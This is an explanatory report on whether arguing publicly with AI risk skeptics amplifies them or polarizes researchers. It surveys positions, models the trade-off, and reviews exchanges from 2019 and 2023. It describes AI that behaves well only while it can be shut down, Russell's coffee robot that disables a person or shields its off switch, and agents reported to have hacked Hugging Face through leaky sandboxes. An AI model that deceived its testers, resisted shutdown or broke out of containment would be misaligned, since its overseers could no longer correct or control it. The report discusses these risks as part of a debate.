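# Does publicly arguing with famous AI risk skeptics amplify them and polarize researchers?

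## Who the skeptics are and what is at stake in answering them

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a civilization-scale catastrophe, up to human extinction. AI researchers disagree about how seriously to take it. Some of the most famous think the risk is negligible, poorly argued for, or a distraction from harms AI already causes. This report calls them skeptics, without implying that they are wrong or arguing in bad faith. Concerned researchers, who think the risk is serious enough to need work now, have argued with them for years on stages, in essays and on social media. It is not obvious that this helps. A public reply may reach people who had heard only one side, but it may also give the skeptic a larger audience and lead researchers to treat a scientific question as a matter of which side they are on.

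The dispute intensified in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, put his post at 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), backed Coxon, estimating a better than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within ten years. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known skeptics, had told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the chance was roughly one in 10 million over a century. Hubinger's figure is at least a million times Ng's, for a period a tenth as long. A gap that large suggests they disagree about the argument itself as well as the numbers to put into it.

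### The argument for AI risk

The argument that AI is dangerous starts with the leading companies' efforts to build systems that choose their own steps toward a goal and surpass people at science, hacking, persuasion and planning. Developers train such a system by rewarding behavior that looks right instead of writing its goals line by line, so its goal may only resemble the one they meant. That is a nuisance in a weak system, but a very capable one would pursue the wrong goal effectively. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, gains money and computing power, and keeps people from altering it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has warned that subgoals of this kind could lead an AI to want to get rid of people even without a human bad actor, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). Developers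 might fail to control such a system because, if it understood them, it could behave well as long as they could shut it down. Their tests would then show nothing wrong until it was too late to act on them.

The argument depends on four claims all being true: such systems are coming, their goals will go wrong, developers will not notice or fix the fault in time, and the result will be a catastrophe rather than just an expensive accident. It does not require the systems to be malicious or conscious. Skeptics differ in which of the four claims they dispute.

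### What each skeptic disputes

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural network method that today's AI runs on. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now heads his own company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, points out that he is the only one of the three laureates who is not deeply concerned. He regards control as an engineering problem. When OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the code-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun said the agents had done what people asked of them. He blamed the "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain them, which he called leaky and horribly designed. He has also argued that intelligence is separate from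 the drive to dominate, which evolution gave to some social animals and engineers need not build into machines. A politician's clever aide, for example, need not want the politician's job.

Concerned researchers reply that their argument requires only a system that gathers power as a means to some other goal, not one with a drive to dominate. Their remaining disagreement with LeCun is about whether engineers will catch such behavior early, and he is confident that they will.

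LeCun's other objection is to the technology. Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text, and he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that they are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) records. He favors systems that build an internal model of the physical world and predict how it will change. His objection to language models looks weaker than it did a few years ago. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software, according to the Korean reporter 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. Those are large exceptions, because an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander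 notes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and hacking agents rely on software skills. Even if language models did stall, the question of risk would apply to whatever replaced them, including LeCun's own designs. LeCun's answer is that AI improves bit by bit in many fields, so no all-conquering system will appear overnight, and that with proper safety standards, developing it is safer than building jets.

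Ng, who helped start Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, also compares AI to aviation. At a conference in New Delhi in the autumn of 2026, he said that engineers cannot control airplanes perfectly but made flying pretty safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults, and that AI is now in the middle of that process. The analogy holds as long as people survive the failures they learn from, and concerned researchers doubt that they would. Ng accepts that AI brings real risks, including to cybersecurity, but NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* quotes him from a September television interview calling extinction "much more science fiction than science". He emphasizes motive more than LeCun does. He says businesses talk up catastrophe because it earns them publicity, persuades investors that the product must be powerful, and pushes governments toward rules that would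 block free competing models. He may well be right about some companies, but the charge applies less to academics, and a warning can be correct even if it serves the interests of whoever gives it.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, regards the extinction scenarios as ungrounded speculation and also objects to the vocabulary used to describe AI. In an interview with Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she complained that prominent people describe AI systems as sentient, devious and scheming, and that politicians half believe them and make policy accordingly. Concerned researchers can restate most of their argument without such words, so this criticism applies more to how they often talk than to what they need to claim. Her demand for evidence is harder to dismiss. Mitchell is not an AI enthusiast either, and worries that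 people will trust these systems too much, hand over control to them and think less for themselves.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of language models, is the hardest to classify. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects extinction by 2030 and doubts that machines will try to take over any time soon, though he presumes that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, will arrive eventually. Even if a superintelligent machine had a motive to kill everyone, he argues, somebody would still have to explain how it could, and he has never seen this done with any sophistication. Yet he found Coxon's account of thinking inside the companies "disconcerting (and plausible)", a remark quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. He expects AI to cause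 deaths, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, and he told PBS News, in *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), that companies cannot be left to police themselves. One of his objections to the people he calls doomers, which he makes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, is that they made things worse by announcing that world-changing AI was close, which gave the companies free publicity and made governments covet the technology.

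The skeptics do not form one camp. Ng suspects that the warnings are a device for getting regulation, while Marcus wants more regulation. LeCun has "zero concerns" about the Hugging Face incident, while Marcus and Mitchell are worried, but about other things. Skeptics outside machine learning are even more varied. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has doubted the scenarios since at least 2018, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls the warnings "made up". No single reply can therefore answer them all. A careful account of why subgoals are dangerous addresses LeCun's point about dominance but not Marcus's question about how the last survivors would die.

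### The people who answer them

Bengio, the most prominent of those who argue back, disagrees with LeCun, his fellow founder of deep learning. According to CBS News (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*), he is the most cited scientist alive. Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with both of them, also argues back. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has compared the risk from superintelligent AI to that of nuclear war. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, campaigns and writes about the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky took it up outside academia, decades before it was popular, and wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

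They differ in how alarmed they are and in how researchers receive them. Soares told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he thinks the death of everyone on the planet is the most likely outcome, a much stronger claim than Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent". Riley remarks that cognitive scientists do not take Yudkowsky seriously. Whether or not that is fair, a researcher who would dismiss an argument from Yudkowsky might consider the same argument from Bengio. Because of this cue-taking (adopting or rejecting a position because of who holds it), the effect of a reply depends partly on who makes it.

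### Forms of engagement and their audiences

"Arguing with skeptics" covers activities with little in common. A stage debate has a motion, a time limit and usually a winner. On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell at the Munk Debates in Canada on the resolution that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The Hub published interviews with all four, recorded before the debate. A social media reply takes minutes to write, has little room for qualifications, and is seen by both people's followers. A written rebuttal is slower and lets each side quote the other exactly and check the sources. In a private conversation, either person can concede a point more easily because nobody is watching, but nobody else learns anything from the conversation unless one of them later talks about it.

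One dispute can move between these forms. In the autumn of 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on social media to a public debate with money at stake. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) recalls declining because competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth, and the two exchanged long essays. Alexander wrote that he agreed about debates but had wanted one anyway, because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonorable and wanted to confront him about it on stage.

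That admission raises a question people often skip, which is whom the reply is for. One possible audience is the skeptic, though most public replies are probably a strange way to change a skeptic's mind. Another is onlookers, and the ones who matter most here are machine learning researchers who have not made up their minds, since they build the systems and choose what to work on. The third is the public, which is larger and less technical, and politicians listen to it. Whether a debate succeeds depends on which audience it is judged by, since the same debate could leave LeCun unmoved, persuade some graduate students and convince television viewers that the experts are simply squabbling.

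One risk of answering a skeptic publicly is amplification, the extra attention a view receives because an opponent responded to it. If a restaurant owner denounces a bad review on local radio, people who would never have seen the review look it up.

Belief polarization happens when two groups' opinions on a question move further apart. For example, drivers and cyclists in a town might disagree mildly about one bicycle lane, but after a year of public meetings the drivers want no lanes anywhere and the cyclists want cars out of the center. Affective polarization happens when the groups grow to dislike and distrust each other, which can happen even if their opinions don't change. Supporters of two rival football clubs may agree on every rule of the game and still refuse to share a train carriage. LeCun calling Anthropic's chief executive "deluded" and Alexander's talk of dishonor both sound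 somewhat like this kind of hostility, but a few insults between famous men do not establish that the researchers on each side dislike each other.

A group marker is a belief that people hold or voice partly to show which group they belong to. A man who moves to a football town may start telling his neighbors that referees are biased against the local club. He may sincerely believe it, but saying it also makes him one of them, so evidence about the referees is less likely to change his mind. If views on AI risk became group markers among researchers, a scientist who changed her mind would seem to be changing sides, which would make even an excellent argument less likely to persuade her.

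### Why "science denier" does not fit

Some of the research on answering skeptics comes from studies of disputes over vaccines and climate change, which made the term "science denier" familiar. A science denier rejects a finding that the relevant scientists have established and nearly all of them accept. AI risk has no such finding. Surveys of researchers show that experts are divided, and the central claim is about machines that nobody has built yet.

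Some of the critics object that forecasts of human extinction from AI can't be tested. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Michael Vermeer, who studies security risks from new technology at RAND, calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they rest on assumptions that nobody can test. Yet his team's study concluded that such threats "cannot be ruled out", according to L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). The objection also applies to forecasts of safety, since Ng's estimate of one in 10 million is as hard to check as Hubinger's 10 percent.

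LeCun won the Turing Award for helping to create deep learning, and he is not rejecting his own field's science. The award is evidence that he understands neural networks, but much weaker evidence that he can foresee their effects on the world. Marcus says that people at the AI companies lack expertise beyond their technical work, and the same caution applies to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton. Onlookers can't settle the matter by deferring to the most eminent researchers, because those researchers disagree. A researcher concerned about AI risk therefore has to answer LeCun with arguments, without the kind of consensus a doctor can cite when answering a vaccine denier.

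## The arguments for replying and for staying silent

In 2012 a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum whose members discussed AI risk years before most researchers did, asked whether estimates of the risk were becoming a "tribalized belief category". The commenter said the rudest recent threads seemed to be about whether AI was dangerous, most recently a thread on a discussion with the AI researcher Pei Wang. Another commenter answered that politicization was probably unavoidable, and much better than nobody caring. People still disagree along roughly those lines. Each position depends on several causal claims, some better supported than others.

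### The case against replying

When a researcher concerned about AI risk answers a skeptic, people who had never seen the skeptic's claim now see it. The two-sided exchange also makes the skeptic look like the leader of a side. Onlookers who admire one of the opponents adopt that person's view without working through the arguments. After enough exchanges, stating a view on AI risk means declaring loyalty to a side, and evidence no longer changes people's views much.

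How many new viewers a reply brings a skeptic depends largely on who is better known. A graduate student who argues with LeCun adds almost nothing to his audience, but Hinton could quickly make an obscure skeptic famous. A prominent opponent may also give the skeptic credibility. Levy (2019), in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, argues that an invitation to speak is itself evidence that the speaker deserves a hearing. He calls this higher-order evidence, which bears on how far to trust a belief rather than directly on its subject. For example, if two friends calculate their equal shares of a restaurant bill as £34 and £36, both should recheck, though neither has learned anything new about the prices. When a university invites a climate skeptic, a later speaker can refute her claims about the climate but can't undo the impression that she is an expert. In reply to a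 reader, Levy added that creationists have sought debates with famous scientists because taking part helps them even if they lose.

This argument applies better to creationists than to LeCun. Levy is writing about views that the organizers have good reason to think are wrong, and there is no consensus on AI risk to give them that reason. LeCun is also already prominent, so if he debates a little-known safety researcher, it is probably the researcher who gains credibility. The argument is stronger for stage debates than for social media, where speakers mostly select themselves.

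Some onlookers see LeCun as the leader of a side. Weiss, commenting on a forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that has long worried about AI), thought it unhealthy that LeCun represented the leader of a kind of "anti-doomerism". His replies to skeptics may not have given him that role, since he also says a good deal unprompted. A debate between two people also hides other positions. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* sorts participants into doomers, realists and boosters, and argues that on almost every important issue two of the three groups agree against the third. For instance, doomers and boosters both expect very fast progress, while realists and boosters both think extinction should not be a big worry now. An audience watching only a doomer and a booster would not hear the realist view.

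There is good evidence that people take cues from those they admire, at least in party politics. *Does More Speech Correct Falsehoods?* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2014) describes an experiment by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen in which conservatives came to favor a generous welfare policy over a stringent one when they heard that 90 percent of House Republicans supported it. Liberals came to favor the stringent policy when they heard that House Democrats supported it. Participants who knew a lot about welfare policy were swayed as much as the rest, and both groups believed they were judging the policies on their merits. Expertise may therefore protect researchers less than they would like to think. But the three deep learning laureates disagree, so a young researcher who admires them gets two cues in one direction and one in the other, rather than the single clear cue a party gives its supporters.

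It is harder to show that people go from taking cues to declaring loyalties. Glaeser and Sunstein cite a study of nanotechnology, a subject on which most Americans had no settled opinion. Among people who read only a brief description, 61 percent of those who favored free markets thought the benefits outweighed the risks, as did 61 percent of those who favored social equality. Among people who read balanced information about the benefits and risks, the figures were 86 percent and 23 percent. Apparently the information let people connect a new subject to an old division. AI researchers have old divisions too, and LeCun has connected AI safety to one of them. He told Forlini that people working on AI safety usually have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a movement he called "super toxic". A researcher who dislikes effective altruists might reject a claim about controlling machines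 because of who tends to make it.

Even so, this link is the most likely to fail. A belief can mark membership of a group only if people can tell which beliefs go with which group, and views on AI are still too mixed for that. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines a related dispute between researchers who work on AI's present harms ("AI ethics") and those who worry about uncontrollable AI ("AI safety"). The dispute became more visible in March 2023, when an open letter with over 30,000 signatories called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and ethics researchers objected that it distracted from harm already under way. Bristow and colleagues warn about ideological sorting, in which people's opinions fall into mutually exclusive packages and us-and-them thinking follows. But they conclude that the two-camp picture is mostly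 false. People within each camp disagree about how fast AI is improving and whether free models are dangerous, and people on both the political left and right take uncontrollable AI seriously.

Bristow and colleagues thanked their helpers without naming them and withheld some references, citing the sensitivity of the topic, so they evidently thought that being associated with the quarrel could harm people. Both camps in that quarrel want to limit AI's harms, and relations between skeptics and concerned researchers could be even worse. In a shorter version of the paper, Bristow and colleagues say the general lessons also apply to the dispute between cautious people and accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster.

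If views on AI risk do not become a matter of loyalty to a side, the main argument against replying is that it brings the skeptics more attention. That is a real drawback, but people can measure it and weigh it against the benefits.

### The case for replying

A famous skeptic already has an audience, so researchers who are concerned about AI risk can't stop the skeptic's claims from spreading by staying quiet. Onlookers who hear no answer may conclude that there isn't one. Some of them are undecided researchers, and a good answer could persuade them even if it never persuades the skeptic. Arguing in public also exposes the concerned researchers' own mistakes.

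LeCun and Ng plainly have the audience, but it may not be the one that concerned researchers imagine. A LessWrong commenter suggested that LeCun is answering popular fears rather than the specialists' case. Many people picture an AI with human urges, the commenter reasoned, and LeCun may think correcting them is more urgent than addressing a subtler argument that fewer people have heard. Others on the forum thought he simply regards the whole worry as fringe. If the first commenter is right, that explains why LeCun keeps returning to the drive to dominate, which concerned researchers say their argument does not require. It also gives those researchers a reason to reply, because a machine learning student who hears only LeCun could easily think he has refuted the specialists.

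Philosophers disagree about what silence implies. Sanford Goldberg has proposed that people in a conversation are entitled to assume by default that a listener who does not object to a claim accepts it. *Silence and Objecting* (2018) criticizes this principle. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, argues that silence does not always communicate assent, even when nothing special about the situation explains the silence.

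The case for replying is weakest where it assumes that silence looks like having no answer. Goldberg's principle concerns conversations, and a post that a million people see is not a conversation with each of them. Hardly anyone will notice that a particular professor failed to respond. One person's silence also doesn't mean that nobody has replied, since anyone can read Bengio's 2024 essay on the arguments against taking AI safety seriously. The assumption is more plausible when a skeptic challenges someone by name, or when a debate organizer announces that nobody would come. Levy accepts that a speaker whom others refuse to hear can present the refusal as evidence of suppression. He says that whether refusing or debating gives a view more legitimacy is partly an empirical question, and that the answer may differ from issue to issue.

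The case for replying can hold without that link as long as replies persuade undecided people. Glaeser and Sunstein explain when they would. Suppose a newspaper accuses an official of corruption and the official denies it in great detail. Supporters are reassured, while critics take the detail as a sign of guilt. Both groups have drawn a reasonable conclusion from the same words, given what they already believed about the official. They offer this partly to explain experiments that found a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthened the belief it was meant to weaken, but they say that hearing the same message usually brings people's beliefs closer together. In their model, a message drives people apart only if listeners start with different views of the person behind it and some doubt that the source is disinterested.

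A reply therefore has a good chance of persuading an undecided researcher who has no strong opinion of either opponent. A reply from an Anthropic employee is unlikely to persuade someone who already agrees with Ng that the warnings are a sales technique, because it will look like more selling. The same reply from an academic with no stake in the company might work.

Glaeser and Sunstein call a messenger of this kind a "surprising validator", someone the audience trusts but would not normally expect to support the message. In one study, a reformed alcoholic was much more persuasive about the importance of not drinking than a lifelong teetotaler. Bristow and colleagues urge AI researchers to act as surprising validators by saying when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. One of their examples is safety researchers who ask colleagues to stop quoting a "p(doom)", a personal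 estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which people of many views criticize as subjective and alarmist. A concerned researcher could do something similar by admitting at the start of a reply to LeCun that OpenAI's sandboxes were badly designed.

That habit would also help the concerned side notice its own errors. Mitchell's complaint about calling machines "devious" and Marcus's request for an account of how everyone would die both have merit, but researchers who talk only to people who share their fears are less likely to hear them. Glaeser and Sunstein note that like-minded groups tend to become more extreme after discussing a subject among themselves, so two camps that never argue with each other could still polarize. Some undecided researchers may also be keeping quiet because they assume nobody else in the field shares their doubts, and a colleague who speaks up shows them that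 others do.

### A break-even example

Both arguments could be right about causes, and the decision would then depend on how large the effects are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people see a skeptic's claim and it moves each of them by an amount *d* toward dismissing AI risk. Assume the skeptic is wrong, so this shift is a loss. A concerned researcher replies, reaches 30 percent of those people, and undoes 60 percent of the shift in each. The gain is 100,000 × 0.3 × 0.6*d*, or 18,000*d*.

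The reply also attracts people who would otherwise have missed the exchange. The claim moves each newcomer by *d* and the reply reverses 0.6*d* of that, leaving a net shift of 0.4*d*. Replying therefore does more good than harm until it attracts 18,000 ÷ 0.4 = 45,000 newcomers. That is one and a half times the 30,000 people the reply reached in the skeptic's original audience, so amplification alone makes replying a mistake only if it is large.

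Now suppose the reply attracts 20,000 newcomers, who lose 8,000*d* in total. That leaves a net gain of 10,000*d*. With the original audience of 30,000, the exchange has 50,000 viewers. Watching it may also make people identify more firmly with a camp and listen less to evidence. If the average harm from this exceeds 10,000*d* ÷ 50,000, or 0.2*d* per viewer, it outweighs the gain.

The calculation reduces to a simple rule. Replying pays when

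*u* > *s* + *h*

where *u* is the share of the shift that the reply undoes, *s* is the share of the exchange's viewers who are newcomers, and *h* is the cost of hardening per viewer, measured in units of *d*. In the example *u* is 0.6 and *s* is 20,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.4, so *h* must stay below 0.2. Changing how persuasive the reply is, with everything else the same, gives these results:

| Share of the shift undone | Newcomers at which replying stops paying, with no hardening | Hardening per viewer that cancels the gain, with 20,000 newcomers |
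|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20,000 | 0 |
| 60% | 45,000 | 0.2*d* |
| 80% | 120,000 | 0.4*d* |

A reply that undoes 80 percent of the skeptic's effect on opinion, rather than 60 percent, can bring the skeptic nearly three times as many newcomers before it does more harm than good. Experimenters can measure how much of a shift in opinion a rebuttal undoes, and websites count at least some of their viewers.

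The size of the hardening effect is the most important unknown, because even a tiny amount could reverse the answer. If *d* is one point on a 100-point scale of concern about AI, the critical amount of hardening is equivalent to a fifth of a point. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need about 245,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, which is far more people than watched the exchange. If hardening accumulates, it might be easier to detect in people who have watched dozens of such quarrels. It might also outlast the change of opinion, in which case an even smaller amount per exchange could reverse the answer.

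### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that newcomers see the claim and the reply together. Some will see only a headline quoting the skeptic's best line and lose the full *d*. Others may never have thought about AI risk, and the exchange could leave them more worried, so reaching them would be a benefit of replying rather than a harm. The skeptic can also answer back, perhaps more persuasively than the first time.

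The example also counts all viewers equally, though a machine learning researcher who is choosing what to work on matters more than someone half-watching television. A reply that moved 200 such researchers might be worth making even if it did slight harm among thousands of other people. However, the example assumes that nobody else will reply. If someone better suited to the job is about to answer, a second answer may mostly add attention and bad temper.

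The most serious omission is the possibility that the skeptic is right. In that case the original claim made people's beliefs more accurate, the reply made them less accurate, and the newcomers were a benefit, though hardening is still a loss. Suppose the concerned researcher is 75 percent sure that the skeptic is wrong, and that misleading people is equally bad in either direction. Before any hardening, the expected gain from replying is then half what it would be if the researcher were certain, and hardening of 0.1*d* per viewer would cancel it. At 50 percent the expected gain is zero. Concerned researchers would object that the errors are not equally bad, since ignoring a real catastrophe is far worse than preparing for an imaginary one. This is fair, but it gives them a reason to be careful about their own confidence as well as a reason to speak.

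The calculation also counts every move toward the skeptic as a loss, even when a concerned researcher discovers a mistake during the argument and admits it. Open argument is useful partly because nobody knows beforehand who will turn out to be wrong.

### The skeptics' charge that alarm does the damage

LeCun faces the same choice and has decided to argue. He sees the people who want to restrict AI as a small group of radicals with rich, frightened donors and a lot of influence over policymakers. The Decoder quotes him as saying it has "become necessary to oppose them". He thinks the warnings already have an audience, and that silence would leave politicians hearing only one side.

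He also thinks the warnings do harm whether or not anyone answers them. He told Axios (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026) that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. Speaking to Forlini, he called such talk from the heads of AI companies "incredibly destructive for everybody", including the industry, and said it was the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

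Marcus thinks warning that AI will kill everybody has been rather good marketing, and says venture capitalists invest billions more whenever someone does it. The same warning could frighten the public and excite investors, so LeCun and Marcus may each be partly right. But investors had other reasons to like AI, and neither man shows how much money the companies would have raised, or how anxious the public would be, without the warnings.

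LeCun and Marcus argue that alarm does harm. That it also divides people is a separate claim, but a plausible one, because a warning that everyone may die invites people to take sides before any skeptic responds. According to Marcus, after Coxon's post, people apparently on the political right spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and one thread portrayed him as a Democratic operative without real evidence. The attackers chose to make the matter partisan, but they were reacting to a warning, not to a debate with a skeptic. If warnings cause most of the division, a concerned researcher who stops answering LeCun but keeps warning the public will prevent very little of it. LeCun's remarks about "paranoia" among effective altruists at AI companies probably add to the division too.

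## What happened in recorded exchanges with skeptics

LeCun has argued with concerned researchers in Facebook comments, on Twitter and on stage since at least 2019. Much of what they said survives word for word, so readers can check whether anyone changed their mind and whether the argument became clearer. These exchanges are a poor sample of arguments with skeptics in general, because people preserved them for their famous participants and LeCun appears in nearly all of them. Nor can we know what onlookers would have thought without them. Only the Munk Debate polled its audience, and the result is harder to interpret than it looks.

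### The coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote a short article for Scientific American, "Don't Fear the Terminator", which argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. LeCun posted it on Facebook, where Russell, Bengio and several others argued with him and Zador in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves the thread. "Instrumental convergence" is the claim that almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on and gain power.

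Russell's example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, with probability *p*, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, ignoring the button is worth 1 − *p* on average and pressing it is worth 1. The robot therefore presses it however small *p* is, even without hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

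LeCun answered that a designer would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out a safeguard. In Russell's example, a safeguard could be a penalty *L* for harming the person, which makes pressing the button worth 1 − *L*. The robot then doesn't press the button whenever *L* is larger than *p*. A penalty bigger than the value of the coffee therefore always works, so LeCun was right that this robot is easy to fix.

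But Zador, who was on LeCun's side, unintentionally gave a reason to doubt that the fix is enough. He wrote that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid. The penalty for harming people does not cover the forcefield, which is worth 1 to the robot, just as the button was. The designer would need to add a penalty for the forcefield, and another for whatever the robot tried next.

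LeCun and Zador also proposed building machines specifically to stop rogue AI systems. LeCun expected the specialized machine to win every time if both had similar computing power. Russell called the idea terrifying, and Bengio took him to mean that the guard machines would have weapons and might also have the wrong goals. LeCun replied that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over AI systems.

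The most useful part of the thread was about Facebook. Russell said that people already build powerful systems with the wrong objectives, such as social media platforms that maximize clicks. LeCun, who then worked at Facebook, said the company had dropped that objective several years earlier. Russell thought this proved that competent people do give powerful systems bad objectives, and LeCun thought it proved that people notice and correct such mistakes. Both were right about Facebook, but they disagree about whether people could still correct the objective of a system much more capable than they are.

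LeCun eventually suggested that he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict every effect of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objective, must do so when harm appears, and should have an easy way to teach the machine. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio answered that as machines and organizations grow more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

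That is a good result for a comment thread that started badly, with LeCun complaining that Russell had called him stupid in Vanity Fair. Bengio deserves much of the credit. He restated each side's case in terms that side could accept, and suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem while Russell would not.

None of the main participants announced a change of mind. One later reviewer thought the thread had changed few minds and might confuse newcomers. Another reader, who took AI risk seriously, wrote that the thread had made them expect trouble mostly from subtle faults, since people would notice the obvious ones. That moved them slightly toward LeCun's position, a change that probably wouldn't have shown up in a vote on who won.

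### LeCun and Yudkowsky on Twitter

In April 2023 LeCun argued with Yudkowsky, and they clarified much less. LeCun had long compared advanced AI to corporations, which he regards as superhuman entities that people control through law. Yudkowsky doubted that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant in every way than the mathematician John von Neumann. He argued that a company is bigger than a person without being much smarter, so people can learn little from controlling companies about controlling something smarter. That argument deserved an answer, but much of the exchange was about who was hurting people. LeCun accused Yudkowsky of scaremongering, and Yudkowsky replied that LeCun held a senior job at Facebook, which he said had contributed to a lot of teenage depression.

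LeCun also repeated a phrase from 2019, saying that without a credible design for such machines, people were discussing "the sex of angels". He added that, at worst, nobody would find a way to make them safe, so nobody would deploy them. A LessWrong commenter saw a better underlying disagreement about how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop. Bengio and LeCun had reached a similar point four years earlier.

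Most onlookers who left a record were on LessWrong and already disagreed with LeCun. Some called him a troll or suspected that his salary explained his views, and one wanted people to press Mark Zuckerberg to replace him. The blogger who preserved the transcript accused him of bad faith and promised to stop covering him unless his views or actions changed substantially. A few commenters objected. One argued that LeCun had a rough plan for building safe AI, and that people who disagreed with him about safety probably also disagreed about how engineers would build advanced AI.

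The reaction looks like affective polarization, but it came from a forum full of LeCun's opponents, so it is weak evidence about machine learning researchers. Unlike the 2019 exchange, this one took place on Twitter, involved Yudkowsky, and had nobody like Bengio to summarize it. Comparing two exchanges cannot separate the effects of these differences. Experiments with conversations designed to locate a disagreement are a better way to do that.

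### The Munk Debate

Two months later LeCun and Mitchell met Bengio and Tegmark on stage in Toronto. The organizer had tried nearly the same resolution in 2021, when, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), Mitchell debated Russell on its podcast. In 2023 each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements followed. The fullest account comes from Karl von Wendt, who writes about AI risk and admits to being "heavily biased" toward the concerned side. Von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) summarizes the speakers' positions roughly as follows:

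| Question | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could superhuman AI arrive in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | Yes, but important parts are missing | No |
| Could people lose control of it? | Yes | Yes | No, because nobody will build AI that isn't safe | No, because AI will stay below human level for a long time |
| Could malicious people use it to cause an existential catastrophe? | Yes | Yes | No, because the good side will have better AI | No, because AI adds little to existing threats |

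LeCun and Mitchell were on the same team but gave incompatible reasons for voting no. Mitchell's argument implied that LeCun's research program would not reach its goal for a very long time, while LeCun's implied that superhuman machines were possible and that their safety depended on engineers doing a difficult job well.

Von Wendt's first version of the table also said that Bengio put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10 to 50 percent. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI and that he had got it by asking reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop to raise their hands. Von Wendt had watched closely and agreed with Bengio, but still got the number wrong on the central question. Other viewers probably misunderstood things too, and Bengio had no chance to correct them.

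Before the debate, The Hub asked the speakers which opposing argument they took most seriously. LeCun named the problem of designing AI for safety, and said that current language models were "intrinsically unsafe". He doubted that simply enlarging them could produce human-level intelligence, but said the result would also be unsafe if it did. He bet that these models would disappear within five years and be replaced by more controllable systems. He had a possible design for such systems but had not built it, "so we don't know if it works". An AI risk skeptic who watched the debate thought LeCun had done well but might have misled the audience a little by not telling them the plan was speculative. LeCun's most important concession, that his design was untested, was therefore clearer in the interview than on stage.

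Mitchell thought malicious users were the only plausible route to catastrophe. She did not believe that AI would give them a uniquely powerful weapon, because society has many layers of protection against sudden shocks. Bengio's main argument was also about people misusing powerful machines, by malice or by mistake. A debate between just those two about how well society would cope with such misuse could have been quite specific, but the resolution, that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", gave them no particular reason to have that debate.

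### The arithmetic of the vote

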